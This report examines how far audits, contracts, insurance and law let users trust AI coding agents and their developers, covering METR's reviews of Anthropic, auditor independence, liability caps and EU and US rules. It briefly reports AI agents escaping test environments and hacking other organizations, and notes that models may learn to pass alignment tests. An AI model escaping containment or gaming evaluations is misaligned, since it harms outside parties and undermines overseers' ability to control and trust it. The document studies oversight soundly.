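METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. Jurkovic and colleagues gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

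A safety conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. It also provides little evidence about lesser harms, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe can still put a flaw in a checkout page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This claim is relevant to hidden objectives, but it covers only catastrophic harm. The report also rates customers' use of the models as less likely to cause a catastrophe than use inside Anthropic.

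METR's review therefore does not certify how Anthropic handles data. METR could be right about misalignment even if Claude Code sent its users' files elsewhere without their consent.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

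A customer who read only the verdicts would have been reassured both times. The criticism is more useful than the verdicts, partly because an evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published it.

### Proposals for graded assurance

Readers can't easily tell how much work was done to justify the words "independently assessed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this visible. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

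| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly particular systems; heavy reliance on what the company supplies | The best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, a look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company | Not yet feasible |
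| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A user worried that the developer itself planted a hidden objective would want level 4. Even the best current audits do not rule out deliberate deception by the company being audited.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behavior of AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Grok Build's uploads fit none of these neatly, because xAI built them on purpose and no thief was involved. Auditors might still catch such an upload when checking a company's security claims, but only if those claims were specific enough to test. The proposal also concerns companies near the state of the art, so it would not apply to a business like HubSpot that builds on another company's model.

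Some researchers doubt that anyone can audit the larger risks yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests.

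That is a good objection to certifying that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and probably to certifying that it has no hidden objective. It doesn't apply to checking for uploads, which cereblab could detect with planted files and a free tool. The leading companies' most ambitious audits so far address the harder problem, but much of what the shop's programmer wants to know requires only ordinary technical work and someone to order it.

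Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. These developers cannot then skip an audit in a year when they expect a bad result. But the law resembles California's SB 53, so auditors will presumably spend most of their time on safety frameworks and catastrophic risk. The law will not cover a small company's coding agent.

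### How far a passed audit should move a user

Suppose that 10% of developers have a serious fault. An audit flags 60% of the faulty developers and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 are faulty and 40 of those pass. Of the 900 sound developers, 855 pass. The chance that a developer who passed has a serious fault is then

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.855) = 0.04 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%.

More generally, if *p* is the share of faulty developers, *d* the share of them that the audit flags, and *f* the share of sound developers it flags by mistake, the chance of a fault after a pass is

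*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

In this example, the pass cuts the programmer's risk by a little more than half. She would learn more from a failure, because 60 of the 105 flagged developers (57%) are faulty.

If the auditors never examine the relevant part, faulty and sound developers pass equally often, and the chance of a fault stays at 10%. A SOC 2 report on a developer's servers, for example, should not change anyone's estimate of whether the model has a hidden objective. If the audit covers only the places where 30% of serious faults occur and still flags 60% of the faults there, it flags 18% of faulty developers overall. A pass then lowers the chance of a fault only slightly, from 10% to about 8.8%.

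An audit is also weaker evidence when the developer can choose its auditor. Suppose a developer can hire up to three auditors, whose errors are independent, and publish only a pass. A faulty developer then gets at least one pass 78% of the time, and the chance that a developer with a published pass is faulty rises from 4.5% to about 8%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

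The numbers are invented, and the detection rate is probably the hardest to estimate. It is also likely to be higher for carelessness than for deliberate deception, because a careless company doesn't hide its records. Passing an audit is therefore better evidence of a developer's competence than of its good faith.

Passing an audit makes harm less likely, but it does not reduce how much users must trust the developer. A developer whose agent holds a key to a shop's database can delete the database just as easily after the audit.

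### Who pays, who gets in and who may publish

An auditor has a reason to be lenient with a client that can dismiss it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

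Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has some of the same problems. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers, so a damning finding could embarrass both companies. Anthropic is candid that pooled or government money would be better, though it says neither exists yet. An evaluator that Anthropic pays is still better than none. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture does not seem to fully meet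 the second condition.

METR was not paid for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, but an unpaid evaluator can still have reasons to be lenient. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

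The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic seems weaker than the other two, given how harshly METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence. The objection about authority is harder to answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But unlike those evaluators, bank examiners are there by law, so a bank can't remove them.

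Anthropic gave METR very different access for each of three assessments that METR published between September and November 2026, and it kept different powers over the text of each. METR (2026) describes the terms for Mythos 5.1, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the terms for the most detailed of the three.

| Published | Subject | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
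|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1's research abilities | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| 20 October | Misalignment risk | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; did neither |
| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive private data | Could redact private information |

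The first assessment relied mainly on information that Anthropic had supplied. METR did not run the hundreds of tests that a reader might infer from the term "independent evaluation."

METR saw much more evidence in the November assessment but could publish less of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about it.

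With this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. OpenAI is following more cautiously and signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had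 promised in September.

It might be better for insurers to pay for audits, since an insurer that overlooks a fault may have to pay for the damage. The company behind AIUC-1 works on this principle. But it also profits when developers want certificates, and The Decoder lists it among AVERI's funders, so those proposing audits are not wholly separate from those selling them.

### Software that changes after the audit

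Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because of changes to the model, the software around it or users' behavior. Claude Code's frequent updates and remote settings make this a practical problem for anyone auditing it.

In the earlier example, suppose that each month 1% of sound developers introduce a serious fault and nobody repairs one. Over six months, the chance that a developer who passed the audit has a fault rises from 4.5% to about 10%, its level before the audit. The chance for an unaudited developer would by then be about 15%, so a passed audit still indicates lower risk, but a one-year certificate justifies less confidence after six months than on the day it was issued.

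Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when an assumption behind them stops being true. They would have auditors periodically review slow-changing areas such as management, return after a major release or incident, and use automated checks for settings and other things that change quickly. Attestation could show that servers are still running the software the auditors examined.

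METR has also moved away from testing single models at release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally over one month. METR (2026) later judged that repeating such company-wide assessments looks much more promising for misalignment than single checks at release, partly because a company may use a model internally for weeks before any customer sees it.

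A developer that knows the date of an audit can fix or hide problems first, and one that knows the auditor's account can send it different remote settings from everyone else's. Auditors could avoid both problems by buying the product under an ordinary name and, without warning the developer, planting marked files and recording the traffic after each update. Working alone on one Mac, cereblab did roughly this. A group of small businesses could probably afford regular checks of the agents they all use, and they would not need the developer's permission to watch their own machines. Checking a client that encrypts its uploads, as ZCode did, would require more skilled work.

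Checks inside the company are far more burdensome. The auditors need standing access, which gives an attacker another way in and may expose customers' data to more people. Staff have to answer questions at short notice. A business customer can seldom insist on such checks unless its contract includes a right to audit. Testing complete agents is also expensive, but Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators who test only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports.

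Anthropic can pay for embedded evaluators, but a small developer or a volunteer project like OpenClaw could not. If customers required such an audit, they would favor the largest developers, including those whose agents send the most data to the developers' servers. A small project can instead publish its code and let users run their own model, which leaves less on the project's servers for an auditor to inspect.

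## Contract terms

A contract can require a developer to keep deleting old chats, while an audit can only show that it deleted them in the past. The contract also settles who pays if the developer fails to do so. The shop's programmer should check the developer's promises and its liability separately, because a developer can make strong promises and still owe her almost nothing for breaking them.

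### Which contract applies

The same agent can come with different contracts. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms on the Team and Enterprise plans and through the API. If the programmer fixes the checkout page using a personal Max plan, she works under the consumer terms. A product with "business" in its name can also fall under a company's general terms. Under Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms, Business Edition customers accept Google's general Terms of Service plus some additions, while the Standard Edition is a Google Cloud service.

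The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the agreement that OpenAI offered businesses from May 2025. OpenAI replaced that agreement on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the new version keeps the twelve-month cap, the arbitration clause and the indemnity for intellectual property, but customers should check whether the other details still apply. Both companies have separate consumer terms for Europe, such as OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*.

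| | Anthropic, consumer | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 8 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 17 June 2025 | 31 May 2025 (since replaced) |
| Training on the user's content | Yes, unless she opts out; rated or flagged content regardless | Yes, unless she opts out | No | No, unless the customer agrees |
| Deletion | See privacy policy | See privacy policy | On request, except backups and legal duties | Within 30 days of the contract ending, with exceptions |
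| Warranty | None | None | Little beyond authority to sign | The service will match its documentation |
| Liability cap | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions |
| Notice of new terms | No fixed period | 30 days if the change materially harms the user | 30 days, except for legal changes | 30 days if OpenAI judges the change material |
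| Notice of a data breach | Not in the terms | Not in the terms | Left to a separate data addendum | "Without undue delay", for personal data |
| Disputes | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Arbitration | Arbitration |

### Promises about conduct

If a developer breaks a promise about its conduct, the customer can usually end the contract and claim damages, and can sometimes get a court to order the developer to stop. But the customer has to find out about the breach first. If Anthropic trained a model on a business customer's code, for example, nothing on the customer's machine would show it.

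Anthropic's promise not to train also has a gap, because it covers only "Customer Content", meaning what the customer or its users submit to the service and what the service sends back. A lawyer could argue that nobody "submitted" a file that the client software uploaded by itself, as Grok Build did. The confidentiality clause would probably still protect such a file, because it covers anything Anthropic would reasonably understand to be confidential.

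Zero data retention is also a promise about conduct, and it is as hard to check as a promise not to train on customer data. If a leak revealed that Anthropic had kept a customer's code, the customer could give notice of a material breach. Anthropic's commercial terms would then allow it 30 days to fix the breach. It could delete the code in that time, but this would not remove any copies that others had already made.

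In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI gave a warranty, or promise, that its services would materially match their documentation, including documentation on its public website. If a page listed everything a client program sends and the program sent more, a business customer could claim that OpenAI had broken the contract. Anthropic gives business customers no such warranty, so they have less recourse if its more detailed documentation turns out to be wrong.

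Most promises to give notice cover changes to the contract's wording. Anthropic may update its consumer software without advance notice. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required it to tell business customers when an update materially reduced what the service could do, and gave them five business days to decide whether to leave. An update like the one that added Claude Code's hidden marker would not trigger this duty, because it removes no function. None of the four contracts requires the developer to tell customers about remote settings.

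In its data processing addendum for business customers, OpenAI (2025) promises to report breaches "without undue delay", but only if they involve personal data. If a thief took only the shop's source code and cloud key from OpenAI's servers, the addendum would not oblige OpenAI to tell the programmer, who would need to cancel the key immediately.

The contracts also restrict some checks a suspicious user might make. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid consumers from reverse-engineering their services, except where the law protects the right to do so. ferstar found ZCode's uploads by reverse-engineering the client. A user who did the same to a closed client under similar terms could lose her account, even if she found something the developer should have disclosed. Open-source clients such as Codex avoid most of this problem because their licences let anyone study the code.

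### Terms that decide who pays

Developers have started to cover agents in their terms, mostly by giving users more duties. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the service does on their behalf. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its "dots and related agentic features" do, share and buy. They also require users to set suitable limits and review the agent's actions. ConductAtlas recorded this change on 30 September. It also recorded that Google Cloud extended its list of forbidden uses to AI agents in October.

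This is close to GitHub's view that users accept the risk of whatever they direct an agent to work on. It is hard to reconcile with how people use agents. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy, but few people could check every command an agent runs to fix a single bug.

Both companies provide their consumer services "as is", which means they don't promise that the services will work. If an agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes the shop's database, its developer has probably not broken the contract. The programmer would have to base her claim on something else, such as negligence, and Anthropic's cap covers negligence too.

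An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider makes a claim. Anthropic requires consumers to indemnify it against claims related to their use of the service. Suppose the programmer's agent publishes customers' addresses and the customers sue Anthropic. On its face, the clause would let Anthropic recover its costs from her without limit, while its liability to her is capped at six months' fees. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organizations.

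Business customers get an indemnity in return, but it covers only claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. It would help if the agent copied a rival's code into the checkout page, but not if the agent leaked the shop's customer list. OpenAI also excludes beta features from its indemnities, so customers have less protection for the newest agent features, where mistakes are probably more common.

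The rules on disputes affect how well small claims deter a developer. OpenAI requires consumers who haven't opted out to bring their claims individually, in arbitration or a small claims court. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50. Anthropic's consumer terms require neither arbitration nor individual claims. Its cap is half of OpenAI's, but 50,000 subscribers with $1,200 claims could try to sue together for $60 million. That prospect would do more to deter a developer from uploading everyone's files than one claim for $2,400.

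### A $250,000 loss

Suppose the programmer has subscribed to an agent for at least a year at $200 a month. Someone at the developer misuses the shop's cloud key, which the agent had sent to the developer's servers. The shop loses $250,000: $40,000 to restore its systems, $60,000 in lost profits, and $150,000 in compensation to customers whose data leaked.

With a cap equal to twelve months' fees, the most she can recover is

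12 × $200 = $2,400, and $2,400 / $250,000 ≈ 1%.

She would bear the other $247,600 herself. If she had subscribed only two months earlier, the cap would be $400.

A higher cap helps only if the contract covers the kind of loss she suffered. Most of these contracts exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, which typically include lost profits. The table assumes that an arbitrator would treat the restoration costs and the compensation as direct losses, which the developer would dispute. The last four rows are invented examples of what a customer might negotiate.

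| Contract | Most she could recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' fees | $1,200 | 0.5% |
| Twelve months' fees | $2,400 | 1% |
| Ten years' fees | $24,000 | 9.6% |
| $1 million cap, lost profits excluded | $190,000 | 76% |
| $1 million cap, lost profits included | $250,000 | 100% |
| Twelve months' fees, plus an uncapped indemnity for customers' claims | $152,400 | 61% |

The indemnity in the last row covers the customers' $150,000 in full because the customers are third parties with claims against the shop. The shop's own losses are still subject to the ordinary cap. A standard intellectual property indemnity would pay nothing here because no copyright or patent is involved.

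Some contracts lift the cap for serious misconduct. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement did so for gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness, and for wilful misconduct. If OpenAI merely failed to follow its security measures, customers could claim lost profits, but the twelve-month cap still applied. Google's general terms cap liability at $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever is more, and ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap and Exclusions* notes that this cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such exception, although the law may supply one.

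These exceptions are useful against a dishonest developer, because secretly taking a customer's files is hard to describe as an accident. But the customer has to prove what the developer knew or intended, and the evidence is mostly in the developer's messages and logs.

### The case for caps

Developers have good reasons to limit their liability. A customer who pays $200 a month can connect an agent to a system worth $50 million, and the developer may never know. The customer chooses the agent's permissions and decides whether to keep backups. If the developer had to cover every loss, careful customers would pay higher prices to subsidize people who give agents production keys. One faulty update could also harm thousands of customers on the same day. In the extreme case of OpenClaw, the MIT licence excludes all liability. This seems fair for software that volunteers give away, since few people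 would contribute if they could lose their house over one bug.

The price argument depends on how often large losses happen. If one customer in 10,000 loses $250,000 in a given year, full compensation would average $25 per customer, about 1% of the $2,400 each pays. If one in 100 does, it would average $2,500, more than the subscription itself. The developer can estimate this rate from incident reports across all its customers, while each customer knows little beyond her own experience. A developer that refuses to raise its cap may be protecting itself from a rare catastrophe, or it may know that its agent goes wrong fairly often.

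The developer is also often better placed to prevent the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Keeping a production key away from her agent is cheapest for the programmer. But only the developer can secure its build system, stop the client from uploading private files, or keep its staff away from stored credentials. Each of these measures protects every customer.

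A fairer contract would set different liability caps for different causes of harm. An ordinary cap is reasonable when an agent makes a mistake with access that its user knowingly gave it. The developer should owe much more for undisclosed uploads, a malicious official update, or misuse of credentials on its own servers. The parties would still argue about mixed cases, such as a hijacked agent with too many permissions, but the developer would have a financial reason to prevent the failures that users can't.

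### Terms that would support trust

Some useful terms already exist in a limited form, mainly for businesses. The table gives the nearest equivalents in the contracts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Useful term | Nearest current equivalent | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of the data sent | OpenAI's warranty that the service matches its documentation | Business customers, under the May 2025 agreement |
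| No undisclosed remote settings | None | Perhaps large customers who negotiate |
| Notice before material changes | 30 days for many changes to the terms; much less for changes to the product | OpenAI's customers; Anthropic's business customers |
| Logs the customer can keep | Administrators may get access to usage logs | ChatGPT Enterprise customers |
| A right to audit | One audit a year at the customer's expense, where data-protection law requires it | OpenAI's business customers |
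| Evidence of deletion | A certificate, under standard clauses for some UK personal data | OpenAI's business customers with such data |
| A higher cap for misuse of credentials | No cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | OpenAI's business customers, under the May 2025 agreement; users under Google's general terms |

If the contract included a complete list of which data the client may send to which addresses, a single planted file found in a request outside that list would prove a breach. Anyone able to read the client's code or record its settings messages could similarly prove a breach of a ban on undisclosed remote settings. These two terms would probably most help small customers, who could rely on other people's tests.

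The rights to audits and evidence of deletion are weaker than they sound. Where the law allows, OpenAI can give the customer a summary of its existing audit reports instead of allowing an inspection. A deletion certificate is a signed statement from the company that held the data. It doesn't show that the data is gone, though it gives the customer grounds to sue if it is false.

Large customers can ask for better terms. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, an order form took priority over the standard terms, so a bank could use one to add a closed list or a higher cap. If both sides signed the form, most later changes to the standard terms did not apply to it. A shop that ordered through a web page did not get this protection and in practice had nobody to negotiate with.

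Developers could offer some of these terms to everyone with little effort. Google already publishes a dated list of changes to its Cloud contracts, including small ones. Maintaining a similar list for remote settings would take some work, but a company that controls the settings must already have a record of them.

### Insurance

The shop's own insurance might cover some of what the developer won't pay. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and US policies commonly do not count electronic data as property. Cyber insurance is a better fit because it typically covers the cost of restoring data and notifying customers after a break-in. But if the agent itself deletes the database with a key the programmer gave it, the insurer may argue that nobody broke in. The shop should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers mistakes by software the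 shop has authorized.

Some insurers are excluding AI from liability coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for some other liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Each insurer decides whether to add such wording, so a shop covered last year should check its renewal documents.

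Other insurers, including the company behind AIUC-1, sell policies written for AI. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has offered cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. That could help if an update doubled an agent's error rate, but it might not if an agent that was as reliable as expected made one disastrous mistake. These policies are mainly for companies that sell or deploy agents, so the programmer would benefit only if the agent's developer had one and owed her money for the loss.

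A customer's insurance does little to make a developer more careful with the customer's data. After paying a claim, the insurer can usually pursue the developer in the customer's place, but only with the rights the customer had. If the contract caps the developer's liability at twelve months of fees, and those fees total $2,400, an insurer that paid out $250,000 could recover no more than that.

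## Legal duties, penalties and reputation

A liability cap limits what the shop's programmer can recover under her contract, but some laws bind a developer whatever its contract says. Data-protection and consumer law, for example, already apply to a developer that secretly uploads a user's files. After the ZCode case, 虎嗅网 argued that security frameworks for agents contain no rules restraining the developer's own conduct, and named the EU AI Act and the guidance of OWASP, a nonprofit that lists common software risks. The claim is roughly right about those two, which mostly deal with dangerous models and outside attackers, but it is wrong about the law in general.

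### A secret upload under the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Git records an author's name and email address with every commit, so a software project's history almost always contains personal data. Grok Build and ZCode both packed up that history. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it.

If the shop is in the EU and its agent uploads the whole repository without telling anyone, the agent's developer has breached its duty to tell people what it collects and why. The developer also needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and it may collect no more than its purpose requires. Debugging, the purpose Musk gave, would probably not justify collecting every user's full history. Gergely reports that xAI did not ask Grok Build's users for permission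 or notify them.

According to 虎嗅网, the English version of Z.ai's privacy policy for ZCode covered text, files and code that users submitted "through conversation", which does not describe a snapshot taken in the background. Z.ai had also promised to tell users and ask for consent before a new feature collected unrelated information.

If the repository contains customer records, the shop has duties too. The shop is the "controller" because it decides why it holds those records, and the developer is normally a "processor" that may use them only on the shop's instructions. A developer that takes the records for its own purposes becomes responsible as a controller, but the shop may still have to report the breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it and tell its customers what happened.

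Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation, including for distress. Authorities can demand records and inspect servers. An authority with jurisdiction over Z.ai could therefore ask for the access logs that Chengming has requested.

These rules may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this position would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so none of this is law yet. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) adds that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal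 data, so names in a Git history would still count as personal data. A clearer right to train on personal data would not by itself remove the duty to tell people about the training.

### Deceptive practices in the United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It also applies this ban to the treatment of small businesses. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

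A 2009 FTC case against the retailer Sears involved something close to a secret upload. Sears paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their online browsing. The software also recorded information from secure sessions, such as bank statements and drug prescription records. Sears had disclosed this deep in a long licence agreement, but the FTC still considered the offer deceptive. Sears settled and agreed to destroy the data.

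A developer therefore takes a risk if it mentions whole-repository uploads only in its terms. The vague label on Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting also gives xAI less protection against the FTC than in a contract dispute, because the FTC could argue that the label misled users by not mentioning the uploads.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it typically obtains an order lasting 20 years and can seek fines of more than $50,000 for each later violation. It has sometimes imposed other penalties, as in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' photos. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act, though state consumer laws may let them sue.

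### Security rules that cover business code

The GDPR does not protect source code that contains no personal data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, will partly fill this gap. Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* includes a requirement to process only the data, "personal or other", that a product needs for its intended purpose. An agent that uploads a whole project to fix one page would have trouble meeting this requirement.

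The developer decides the intended purpose. The official text, as copied by Springlex (2024), defines it by the manufacturer's own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Z.ai could have included indexing projects on its servers in ZCode's intended purpose, but it would have had to do so in writing, where a customer or researcher might have read it.

Another requirement is to protect programs and their configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". This is presumably aimed at attackers. A lawyer could argue that it also covers settings the developer changes remotely without the user's agreement, though the developer would reply that the user authorized such changes by accepting its terms.

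These requirements do not apply yet. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the main obligations follow on 11 December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Companies must now give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. A malicious official release like the one Amazon shipped in 2025 would probably have to be reported, but Grok Build's uploads would not, because no attacker was involved.

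Most developers will also check their own compliance. Under one procedure in the final text from the Council of the EU, the manufacturer declares "on its sole responsibility" that its product meets the requirements. Stricter procedures apply to a list of important products that includes browsers, password managers and operating systems. Coding agents are not on the list, but an agent sold as a browser may be.

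### Missing rules and weak enforcement

| Conduct | Is there a rule against it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly uploading personal data | Yes, in the EU | Authorities first have to learn of it, and cases can take years |
| Misleading US users about what a setting does | Yes | Usually no federal fine for a first offence |
| Secretly uploading business code without personal data | Partly, through trade-secret law and, from December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act | The owner must prove a wrongful taking; most developers assess themselves |
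| Using undisclosed remote settings | No specific rule | Nobody has to publish a list of them |
| Keeping personal data after promising to delete it | Yes, in the EU and the US | Users cannot inspect the servers |

For Grok Build and ZCode, the larger problem is enforcement. 虎嗅网 is more convincing when it points out that individuals, not regulators or auditors, discovered the year's cases. Z.ai, too, was subject to existing rules. Since 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has required companies to collect no more personal data than they need, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

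The OECD's *ByteDance AI Coding Tool Trae IDE Secretly Collects User Data Despite Opt-Outs* (2025) reports that Trae kept sending information after users had disabled usage statistics. The entry calls this a possible breach of data-protection duties, but its text is AI-generated and is not a legal finding.

Even a well-funded regulator can take years to fine a company. Ireland's data-protection authority opened an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European data to China in September 2021 and announced a €530 million fine in May 2025. An agent developer could release hundreds of versions in that time. Collecting a fine would be harder if the company had no staff or assets in the EU.

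### Losses from a defective agent

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Developers cannot use contract terms to limit this liability.

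EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, confirmed the date five days before the deadline. By then, Germany had published its law, on 27 October, but Austria had only a draft. Private parties generally cannot sue each other under a directive until a country has put it into national law, so an Austrian user may have to wait to sue under the new rules. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially.

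The new law would do little for the shop, because it compensates only natural persons and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes the programmer's family photos, and she has no backup | Yes |
| It deletes the shop's database | No, because the data is for work |
| It deletes files she uses both privately and for work | No |
| It damages a laptop she uses both privately and for work | Yes, for the laptop itself |
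| The developer leaks customers' addresses | No, though the GDPR may apply |
| The shop loses sales while its checkout page is down | No |

None of the $250,000 loss in the earlier example would qualify. The law could still influence how developers build agents, because one faulty update might destroy thousands of people's private files.

Its rules are generous to those people. A developer cannot excuse an unsafe agent by warning users to check every action. If a hijacker exploits a defect in the agent, the hijacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the developer owes. A court can presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely. But a user who carelessly refuses security updates may receive less compensation, which is another disadvantage of freezing an agent's version.

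The law exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover OpenClaw. But a company that builds a commercial product on OpenClaw can be liable for defects in OpenClaw's code.

### The Commission's powers over model makers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began on 2 August 2026, although amendments in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines.

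In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but its AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that they could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

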